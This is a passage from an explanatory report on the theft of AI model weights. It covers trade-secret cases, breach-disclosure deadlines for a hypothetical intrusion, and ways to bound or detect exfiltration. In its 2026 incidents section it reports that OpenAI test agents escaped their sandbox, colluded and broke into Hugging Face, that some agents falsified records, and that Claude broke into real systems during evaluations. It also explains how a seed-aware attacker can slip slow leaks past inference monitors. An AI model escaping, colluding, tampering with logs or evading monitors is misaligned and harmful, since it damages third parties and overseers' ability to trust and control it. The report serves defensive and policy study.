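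Courts must also order restitution for the victim's actual losses, but the amount is usually small compared with the value of the secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* gives the figures for Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car program, and another of the department's announcements gives them for Chenguang Gong, who took missile-detection technology.

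| Defendant | Prison term | Restitution | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | A day under 12 months | About $189,000 | $25,000 or $2,500 |
| Levandowski | 18 months | $756,499 | $95,000 |
| Gong | 46 months | $77,408 | $100,000 |

Mint reports Ding's fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026) reports it as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Gong received the longest prison sentence but the smallest restitution order, so neither reliably indicates how much damage a theft did.

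Ding is appealing his conviction. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require a jury verdict, so the government could act against his business network without proving in court that anyone in it had used Google's files.

### xAI's lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, accusing him of stealing trade secrets. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken the source code of its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI.

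Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that the employees used any stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

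Several news reports misleadingly said that xAI had "failed to prove" its case. At this stage a company only has to allege, not prove, facts that would make the defendant liable. Lin did not find that OpenAI's models were free of xAI's code, and the ruling did not decide xAI's claim against Li.

The rule is hard on an owner that can't see what happened to its secrets. The best evidence of use would be in OpenAI's files and its staff's memories, but a plaintiff can normally demand that evidence only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, which requires already knowing something about what the rival did. American Superconductor knew enough because it had found its unreleased code in a Sinovel turbine. But the rule exists for a good reason. Engineers often move between AI companies, and if hiring one were enough to open the new employer's files to the old one, any company could use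 a lawsuit to read its competitors' source code.

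## Reporting deadlines that fall before the extent is known

xAI could choose when to sue OpenAI, but a company that discovers an intruder often has to tell a regulator within days, long before it knows what he took. Disclosure rules differ in what starts the clock and in who bears the doubt when the evidence is missing. They also differ in whether the victim must come back later to fill in the blanks.

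### An intruder in the weight store

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, day 0, an AI developer discovers that an intruder has had access to the servers that hold its models' weights for 40 days. The developer's logs cover only the last 10 of those days and show no copying.

If the intruder was equally likely to copy the weights on any of the 40 days, and the logs would certainly have recorded a copy made on the 10 days they cover, the detection coverage is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. An investigator who put the chance of theft at 50 per cent before reading the logs would still put it at 43 per cent after finding them clean. The real coverage is probably lower, because an intruder who has found the weights has little reason to wait a month before copying them.

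Not every rule would apply if the servers held only the model's weights. So suppose they also held customers' conversations with the model, patient records that the developer processes for a hospital, and controlled technical papers from a defence contract. The developer is listed on an American stock exchange, sells its model in Europe, and trained it with enough computing power to fall under the new state laws on AI.

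### Personal and health data

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the data protection authority after it becomes "aware" of a personal data breach. Unauthorised access counts as a breach even without proof that data was copied. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, says in its guidelines that an organisation is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation before that point.

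The organisation can skip the notice only if it can demonstrate that the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. With 30 days of logs missing, the developer could hardly demonstrate this for the conversations. Its notice must give the approximate number of people and records affected "where possible". It can supply the remaining information in phases, but without undue further delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice only where the risk is high.

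The weights themselves might count as personal data. The Board said in a December 2024 opinion that regulators can't always treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous, since someone may be able to extract the data from it. A developer that relies on its weights being anonymous would have to show that they are.

The American rule for health data puts the burden of proof on the victim more explicitly. Under the breach notification rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), any impermissible access to patient information is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability" that someone compromised the information. It has to consider at least four factors:

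- what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it;
- who the unauthorised person was;
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed the information;
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk since.

The developer can't answer the third question for 30 of the 40 days, and it doesn't know who the intruder was. A probability of 43 per cent is not low, so the developer has to treat the incident as a breach. As the hospital's contractor, it must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. The hospital then has up to 60 days to tell the patients and, if there are 500 or more, the Department of Health and Human Services. Unless the developer is legally the hospital's agent, the second period starts only when the hospital learns of the breach, so the patients might not be told until day 120.

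The presumption dates from 2013. Under the department's interim rule of 2009, an organisation had to give notice only if the incident posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. The department dropped that test because organisations could read it as setting a higher threshold than intended. Under the newer rule, a hospital can avoid sending the letters if its logs show that nobody opened the files.

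### Investors and the Pentagon

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began requiring listed companies to report serious cyber incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. A company must report within four business days of deciding that an incident is "material", meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably think it important. There is no fixed deadline for that decision, but the company must make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

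This leaves a slow company some room, but less than it might seem. When the SEC adopted the rule, it wrote that a company should not put off deciding whether an incident is material because it does not know the full extent, and that it may know enough to decide once an intruder has reached what the company considers its "crown jewels". For an AI developer, the weights of its best model qualify. If the developer's board decides on day 9 that the intrusion is material, the form is due on day 15. The company must state which required facts it does not yet know, and amend the form within four business days of learning them. The Attorney General can delay publication that would endanger national security or public safety.

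Many companies filed under Item 1.05 before they had decided whether the incident was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked them to use a different item of the form in such cases, so that investors could tell a material incident from a precautionary notice.

The Defense Department's contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, deals most directly with uncertainty. A contractor must report a cyber incident affecting certain defence information, or the systems that hold it, within 72 hours of discovery. The clause defines "compromise" to include cases in which the copying of information to unauthorised media "may have occurred". A contractor that has lost its logs therefore has the same deadline as one that knows its files were copied.

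The contractor must also search for signs of which computers, accounts and data the intruder reached, and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after its report. If the department decides to assess the damage, it can ask for those images and for everything the contractor has learned. This division of labour is sensible because the contractor reports early and knows its own network, while the government may know what the intruder's other victims lost. But the clause protects defence information, which would not normally include a commercial model's weights.

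### State laws that wait for an injury

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier models. All three laws mention stolen weights, but none requires the developer in the example to report as long as nobody has been hurt.

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This clause would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model if no death or injury resulted.

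New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) contains the same condition in the same words, but the reporting period is shorter and starts on less evidence. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour period that starts at reasonable belief, and the report goes to both the state emergency agency and the Attorney General.

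Under the "reasonable belief" standard, a developer must have reason to believe that an injury occurred as well as an intrusion, so suspecting a theft is not enough. The three states do not require a report until the developer can answer the last of the seven questions that separate a break-in from a harm. The developer would have to learn that someone had been hurt, that a copy of its model had contributed, and that the copy came from the intrusion. If the thief ran the model on his own computers, the developer might never find out any of this.

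All three laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone, so the deadline, read literally, covers a theft only when there is a danger of further injuries.

An incident can also meet the definition through "catastrophic risk", which covers harm from a frontier model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, or that commits a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. The harm must amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. If an AI agent acting on its own stole weights worth more than $1 billion, a prosecutor might argue that the theft was such a loss. The developer would reply that it still had its weights,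 and in Illinois it could add that a fall in the value of its shares does not count.

New York's original law was broader. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights as a reportable incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025, and on 6 January the legislature took up an amendment she had negotiated, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article.

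The original wording suits uncertain cases much better. The developer in the example knows that someone had unauthorised access to its weights, but not whether anyone copied them. Under the original wording, it would only have had to decide whether that access showed an increased risk of critical harm. For a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon, the answer would probably have been yes, and the report would have been due on day 3.

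Lawmakers had reasons for a narrow definition. Under a broader one, developers might overwhelm a small state office with reports of every stray login, and each report would describe a weakness that other intruders could use. But the laws exempt the reports from public-records requests, and a state could have reduced their number by covering only access to complete sets of weights. A stronger reason is that a state emergency office can do little about espionage and the federal government is better placed to respond. However, the state laws do not require developers to tell the federal government either.

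California's legislature said it wanted timely reports so that the government could respond to "ongoing and emerging risks". A report that comes after an injury is too late for most of that purpose. Requiring an injury also favours developers with poor records, because they are less likely to connect an injury with a theft. HIPAA instead puts organisations with poor records at a disadvantage. Congress's rule for classified intelligence at least requires notice within seven days when a significant compromise is only "potential".

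Authorities could still learn of a suspected theft indirectly. Large developers in California must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. A developer whose framework promised to report suspected thefts would therefore have to report them. Developers also must not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so one that assured the public after an intrusion like this that its weights were safe could violate this rule. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect a developer that had disclosed the missing logs.

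From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor, who can see unredacted material and must report significant departures from the framework. An audit could expose a badly handled intrusion, but perhaps a year later. The maximum penalty in Illinois for failing to report a critical safety incident is $1 million for a first violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions on training.

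### The European code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance. The code requires a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal.

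According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), providers then have to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A provider that lacks a required fact records that it is missing. The Commission published a template for the reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for providers to send an early, incomplete report.

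It is less clear whether a suspected theft counts. The suspicion that the code describes is about whether the provider's model played a part in causing a breach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four harmful outcomes, such as death or serious harm to a person, and that the theft of a model is not among them unless it counts as serious harm to property. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions that the code leaves open.

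The Commission's draft guidance doesn't help, because it covers a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That rule allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and lets a company send an incomplete first report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

In the example, the developer should probably report by day 5. Forty days of unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a serious breach on any ordinary reading, whether or not the intruder copied them. But a developer could make a case for waiting until it had proof of exfiltration, and one that had not signed the code would only have to report "without undue delay".

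### What the developer owes, and when

The table assumes that the developer has signed the European code. It also assumes that on day 200 the developer learns that someone used a stolen copy of the model to injure people, because the state laws would otherwise require nothing.

| Rule | Is suspected copying enough? | Due | To whom | Must the developer add facts later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for personal data | Day 3 | Data protection authority | Yes, in phases |
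| HIPAA | Yes, for patient data | Day 60 at the latest | The hospital, which tells patients and the health department | Yes, as it learns them |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Yes, if material | Day 15, after a decision on day 9 | Investors | Yes, within four business days |
| DFARS clause | Yes, for defence information | Day 3; images kept until day 93 | Defense Department | Yes, on request |
| EU code of practice | Probably | Day 5 | AI Office | Yes, every four weeks |
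| California | No, only after an injury | Day 215 | Office of Emergency Services | Optional |
| New York | No, only after an injury | Day 203 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Optional |
| Illinois | No, only after an injury | Day 203 | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Optional |

By day 3 the developer has to tell a European regulator about the conversations and the Pentagon about the contract papers. The weights are likely the most valuable thing on the servers, but if they had been the only thing there, a private developer that had not signed the code might have had no fixed deadline. Its only clear duty would have been whatever Article 55 requires.

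### What early notices got wrong

Early notices are often wrong about the extent. Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its owner, UnitedHealth, told investors that it suspected an intruder associated with a nation-state and had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to have a material financial impact. The attackers turned out to be a criminal gang, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion that year. In July Change Healthcare told the health department that 500 people were affected, a placeholder that met the department's threshold for large breaches. It raised the number to 100 million in October, to 190 million the following January, and eventually to 192.7 million.

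A placeholder figure is harmless if readers know it is one, but a confident number based on an incomplete search does more damage because people act on it. In early November 2023 Okta, which sells login systems to other companies, said that an intruder in its customer support system had reached files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1 per cent of its customers. At the end of the month it said the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, except some government customers on separate systems.

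Okta found the mistake by recreating the reports that the intruder had run. One of the intruder's files was larger than the investigators' version because the investigators had applied filters that the intruder had not used. For several weeks, customers whom Okta had told they were unaffected did not know that the intruder had a list of their administrators and could send those administrators fake messages.

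Sometimes the first number reported is correct but covers only part of the damage. The genetic-testing company 23andMe told investors in December 2023 that an intruder had entered about 14,000 accounts. The intruder had used those accounts' links to the profiles of possible relatives to collect information on about 6.9 million people.

Early numbers can also be too high. In November 2018 the hotel company Marriott announced that a breach of a reservation database might affect up to 500 million guests. Five weeks later it lowered the upper limit to about 383 million records, some of them duplicates. Marriott had started from an inventory of the database, while Okta and 23andMe had started from traces of what the intruder did. Counts based on traces tend to rise as investigators find more of them, while counts based on an inventory tend to fall as investigators rule records out. OPM's totals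 rose after its breach, but they mixed both kinds of count. These famous cases don't show how often early notices are wrong, because a company whose first estimate was right seldom makes the news.

The rules on later amendments therefore matter as much as the deadlines. The SEC's four-day limit for new facts and the European code's monthly updates require a company to correct its earlier report. In the three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but doesn't have to, so an early, reassuring version could stay on file with the state indefinitely.

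On day 3 the developer in the example should avoid telling anyone that it has "no evidence" that the intruder took the weights. That would be true, but readers would take it to cover all 40 days. The developer could write that an intruder had access from 20 January, that the developer's logs begin on 19 February and show no copying, and that it cannot tell what happened between those dates. It could send that statement to every regulator on the list and would have to withdraw part of it only if the investigation changed the dates.

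## Finding out whether model weights were copied

On day 3, the developer in the last example could say only that an intruder had been in its weight store for 40 days and that its logs covered the last ten. To learn more, it can look for other records of the 30 missing days, much as NSA investigators did to work out what Edward Snowden had touched. It can also measure the traffic that left its systems and check whether there was enough of it to contain a copy of the model. This works better for weights than for most secrets, because a working copy of a frontier model is very large.

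### Where developers keep weights

A developer has many copies of its best model. The training cluster saves the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The finished model goes into storage and from there to the inference servers, which run it for customers. If the developer rents computers from a cloud company, some copies are in that company's data centres. Researchers may keep copies to experiment on.

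In 2024 RAND published a study of how to protect model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, it identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It also defined five levels of security. The third can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The study is about prevention, but an assessor can use its list of attacks as a checklist and ask whether each one would have left a record.

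| Where the weights are | Records the developer could keep | What those records could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Which account or program read each checkpoint | An administrator who moves checkpoints as part of the job |
| Storage | Every read of a weight file, and every use of the key that decrypts it | Copies that someone took from a machine where the weights were already decrypted |
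| Inference servers | Every time a server loads the weights, and what it sends out | Small leaks inside ordinary replies |
| Cloud partner | The partner's own access and traffic logs | Whatever the contract does not let the developer see |
| Staff copies | Files on company machines, and use of removable drives | Copies on personal devices |

Systems that store and run models routinely move very large files, so an alarm for large transfers is of little use there. The NSA's alarms missed Snowden for the same reason. A developer can do better by checking that every complete read of the weights from storage has a known reason. Every inference server loads the whole model when it starts, so the number of complete reads should equal the number of starts plus any known backups and experiments. Suppose the storage logs show 412 complete reads in 40 days and the developer can account for 409. Investigators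 then have three reads to explain. However, an intruder who copied the weights from a server that had already loaded them would not have caused an extra read.

### The volume bound

A model's parameters are the individual numbers that make up its weights, and a computer can store each one using more or fewer bits. There are eight bits in a byte, so the size of a copy in bytes is:

size = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

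The table shows how large a copy of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would be and how long it would take to send. The French developer Mistral AI published that parameter count in October 2026.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Time at 10 megabytes a second | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 terabytes | 58 hours | 24 days |
| 8 | 1.05 terabytes | 29 hours | 12 days |
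| 4 | 0.53 terabytes | 15 hours | 6 days |

Storing the numbers with fewer bits makes the model somewhat less accurate, but a thief may accept that. The assessor should therefore use the size of the smallest copy a thief would still want. That copy may use fewer than four bits per number, since *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats heavier compression as a way to make theft easier.

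If the unexplained traffic that left by a given route during the exposure window totals less than the smallest usable copy of the weights, nobody took a complete copy by that route. The developer can establish this from a count of bytes, without knowing who the intruder was or what he did. Network equipment and cloud bills often provide that count even where nobody logged individual files.

Suppose the developer finds that its weight store and inference servers sent out 60 terabytes during the 40 days, and that it can match 59.7 of them to customers, backups and partners. The remaining 0.3 terabytes is smaller than a 4-bit copy, so the developer can rule out a complete theft through that traffic. But it is smaller by only about 0.23 terabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the total sent. If the traffic records could be wrong by 1 per cent, the developer can't rule out a complete theft. The more data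 a company sends out, the more accurate its records must be to rule out the loss of one model.

The bound also has to cover the whole window and every machine. An intruder with 40 days could send a 4-bit copy at about 150 kilobytes a second, roughly the rate of a video call, and an alarm for sudden bursts would miss it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Each server's share of the 8-bit copy would be about 105 megabytes, which would look insignificant unless somebody added up the total across all the servers.

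A successful bound can change the assessment a good deal. The logs alone reduced the estimated chance of theft only from 50 to 43 per cent. If the investigator judges that the traffic records and the logs together would have exposed three-quarters of the ways the theft could have happened, the estimate falls to 20 per cent.

### What the bound cannot cover

The remaining quarter consists largely of routes that nobody measured. Someone could carry a terabyte out of the building on a drive the size of a matchbox, or a courier could take a backup to another site, and neither would add to the network traffic. The traffic count may also leave out a forgotten network connection.

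If a partner such as a cloud company holds a copy of the weights, the developer's own traffic logs don't show who read it there. The assessor needs the partner's records and has to judge how good they are, since a partner with poor logs, like OPM's contractor KeyPoint, can truthfully say that it has seen no evidence of a compromise.

The bound also rules out only complete copies. Part of a model usually won't run by itself, but a thief may already have the rest or be able to get it elsewhere. In the example, the developer has yet to account for 0.3 terabytes, which is more than half the size of a 4-bit copy.

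An assessment can't put a useful upper limit on how much of a developer's research methods was taken. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. A developer can concentrate its weights on a few secured servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass one on in a conversation or read it off a screen. Insights can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

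An intruder who spent 40 days near the weights may well have read the code that produced them, and copying a few megabytes of code would not show up in any traffic count. The developer could prove that its weights were never copied and still have lost a year's lead. Losing the weights and losing the code also overlap, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

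### Leaks inside ordinary replies

Some of the 59.7 terabytes that the developer accounted for could also have carried pieces of the weights, because an intruder who controlled the inference server could have hidden them in normal-looking replies to real customers. No developer can close this route completely, since an inference server has to send out text.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect weights hidden in a model's replies by running the same question again on a separate, trusted machine and comparing the answers. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, but a starting number called a seed fixes those random choices, so two uncompromised machines given the same question and seed should nearly always produce the same tokens. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, which causes occasional mismatches, and an intruder could hide data among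 them. In the paper's example of a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of replies a day, the check limits hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day. Stealing the model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This comparison gives a damage assessor another upper limit on how much data was taken. Over the 40-day window, the hidden loss would be at most about 200 gigabytes, well below a usable copy. A slower leak may not be worth much, since better models may be on sale by the time the thief has the whole one. In principle, a developer that kept its questions, replies and seeds could run the comparison after discovering an intruder. The drawback is that it would have to keep its customers' conversations, which could also be stolen.

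If such a check runs continuously, innocent mismatches pile up and any crude alarm will eventually go off. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor designed to avoid this. Warr works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and also co-wrote the earlier paper. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each reply it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch, and by a number below 1 if it does not. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. The paper proves that the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1 per cent however long the monitor runs, provided that the customers' questions and the serving software stay like those in the innocent sample used to set it up.

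The monitor was tested on four openly available models, with 1,000 simulated runs of 250 replies for each kind of leak. It detected every leak by an attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could leak less and hide better. Against that attacker, the monitor caught every run in some settings and none in others, depending on the model and the rate of the leak.

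The newer paper also tested the 2025 paper's detection rule as a simple alarm. The rule missed the cruder attacker completely and went off on nearly all the innocent runs. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2025 paper did not specify how to combine evidence over time and the newer paper had to choose a way.

Assessors seldom have a measured figure for detection coverage, and here it ranges from 100 per cent to zero depending on what the attacker knew. An intruder who has taken over an inference server may well have found the seed, so a careful assessor would not rely on the 100 per cent. She can still compare the number of tokens a leak would need with the number the developer has sold. At 0.03 bits per token, a rate that went undetected on one of the models, leaking a 4-bit copy of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take about 140 trillion tokens. According to the paper, such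 a slow leak could still carry a small secret, such as a password, which might let the intruder reach far more by another route. The four models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a commercial model many times larger.

### Three investigations in 2026

No public case shows how well a developer could use its own records to trace a stolen model. In 2026, however, two developers had to reconstruct what their own AI agents (models that use computer tools to carry out tasks) had done. The agents were not trying to steal weights, but the investigations show what kind of records developers have and what they can learn from them.

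In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, has a timeline that dates events to the minute and begins on 20 April, about three months before anyone connected the agents with the break-in. It also identifies particular files that the agents took, including one of 731 megabytes. An assessor who could trace the copying of weights in this detail would have little need to estimate a limit on how much was copied.

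These records did not lead to a quick response. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Staff investigated both, and after the second they took a compromised system offline and preserved its storage. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that agents were working together. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI first contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the breach to the agents only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Neither company could have settled the question so quickly from its own logs.

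Some of OpenAI's conclusions rest on an absence of evidence. For example, the agents had planted an altered file in one of its systems. OpenAI confirmed that the file was there but "found no evidence" that any other program had run it. It may well be true that none did, but OpenAI does not say in its report how likely the logs were to record such an event, so readers cannot judge the finding.

By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down everything running the family of models responsible and locked down its weights. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family still in use. OpenAI knew which models it was looking for and had good reason to hurry, but its first list of copies was still incomplete. An assessor who calculates a volume bound from the known copies could also miss one.

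OpenAI then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and began to encrypt them under new keys. This helps against someone who has stolen an old key but not yet the files, though it does nothing about copies already taken.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view of the same incident. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts recording step by step what each agent did and reasoned. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack.

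The data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of events. They could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July. There was too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

In about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts, an agent had falsified the record, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records. In any later investigation, an assessor should ask whether an intruder could have altered the log she is reading, because such a log has lower detection coverage than one he could not reach.

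OpenAI also chose which dates the outside investigators could cover, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions, and that OpenAI shared more transcripts after METR pointed out that the data was incomplete. METR did not check OpenAI's own report, so the two reports do not fully confirm each other. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts, the models themselves, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. For a suspected theft of weights, the equivalent would be the raw access and traffic logs, including those of the cloud partner.

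Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. Neither company had noticed. Records of the break-ins had existed for up to three months, but nobody had searched them for such incidents.

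The two victims that Anthropic had reached had not detected the break-ins, and learned of them only because Anthropic, the intruder's owner, kept transcripts and told them. OpenAI's reconstruction also drew heavily on transcripts of the agents' own reasoning. A human thief leaves no such transcripts for the victim to read, so both cases probably make a theft of weights look easier to reconstruct than it would be.

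OpenAI says it has since begun monitoring approved network connections for exfiltration and unusual volumes. These two measures are the most relevant to stolen weights, but the company does not say how small or slow a leak they would catch. It also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible for an incident the company has already studied, but the system would not detect an employee copying weights onto a drive.

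### Reported thefts of weights

By December 2026 no developer had publicly reported that someone had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 someone posted a copy of LLaMA, a model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, on an online forum. Meta did not need to measure network traffic to know that the weights had been copied, because anyone could download them.

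American developers' public accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation doesn't require a copy of the weights, although headlines call it stealing. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned of similar campaigns by six Chinese firms against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

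Distillation is also much easier for the victim to count, because every exchange passes through the developer's own servers. Anthropic could therefore report how many accounts and exchanges were involved, even if it had to infer who was behind them. Someone who runs stolen weights on his own computers sends no data to the developer.

The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. If developers noticed half of all thefts and announced one in five of those, the public would hear about one theft in ten. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a particular model had been stolen should then lower that estimate only to about 9 per cent after finding no report. The true figures are unknown, but developers have little reason to announce a theft, and the American state laws on frontier models do not require them to report one until somebody is hurt.

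## Testing whether a rival's model derives from stolen weights

A developer whose own records can't show whether an intruder copied its weights may get evidence later, if a rival releases a model that behaves suspiciously like its own. American specialists faced the same problem with China's warheads after the W-88 leak, and the likelihood ratio works the same way here. But a model is easier to examine than a warhead, because its owner often lets the public query it and sometimes publishes its weights.

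| What the rival does | What the developer can examine | Best test | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Every number in the model | Compare the two sets of weights position by position | Elaborate disguise |
| Sells access only | Replies, sometimes with probabilities | Look for traces of the developer's own training, or for a planted marker | Heavy retraining, or filtering the replies |
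| Uses the model in secret | Nothing, or some text the model wrote | Check whether the text came from the developer's model | Publishing nothing |

### Comparing the weights

A developer sets a model's weights to random numbers before training. Training changes these numbers greatly but leaves traces of them. Two models that started from different random numbers therefore end up with different weights in the same positions, even if they learned from the same data and behave alike. A match suggests copying, because a developer working independently would have no reason to reproduce the same weights.

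*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models are unrelated. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, so if two models are unrelated, there is no reason to expect the fifth unit of one to resemble the fifth unit of the other. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were unrelated.

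The researchers compared 21 public models of the same design, in 210 pairs. The p-value was extremely small for all 69 related pairs. The test also linked a model to its parent after the model had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the parent's original training. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts. The p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, about what chance would produce. However, those two models had trained on at most 18 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model.

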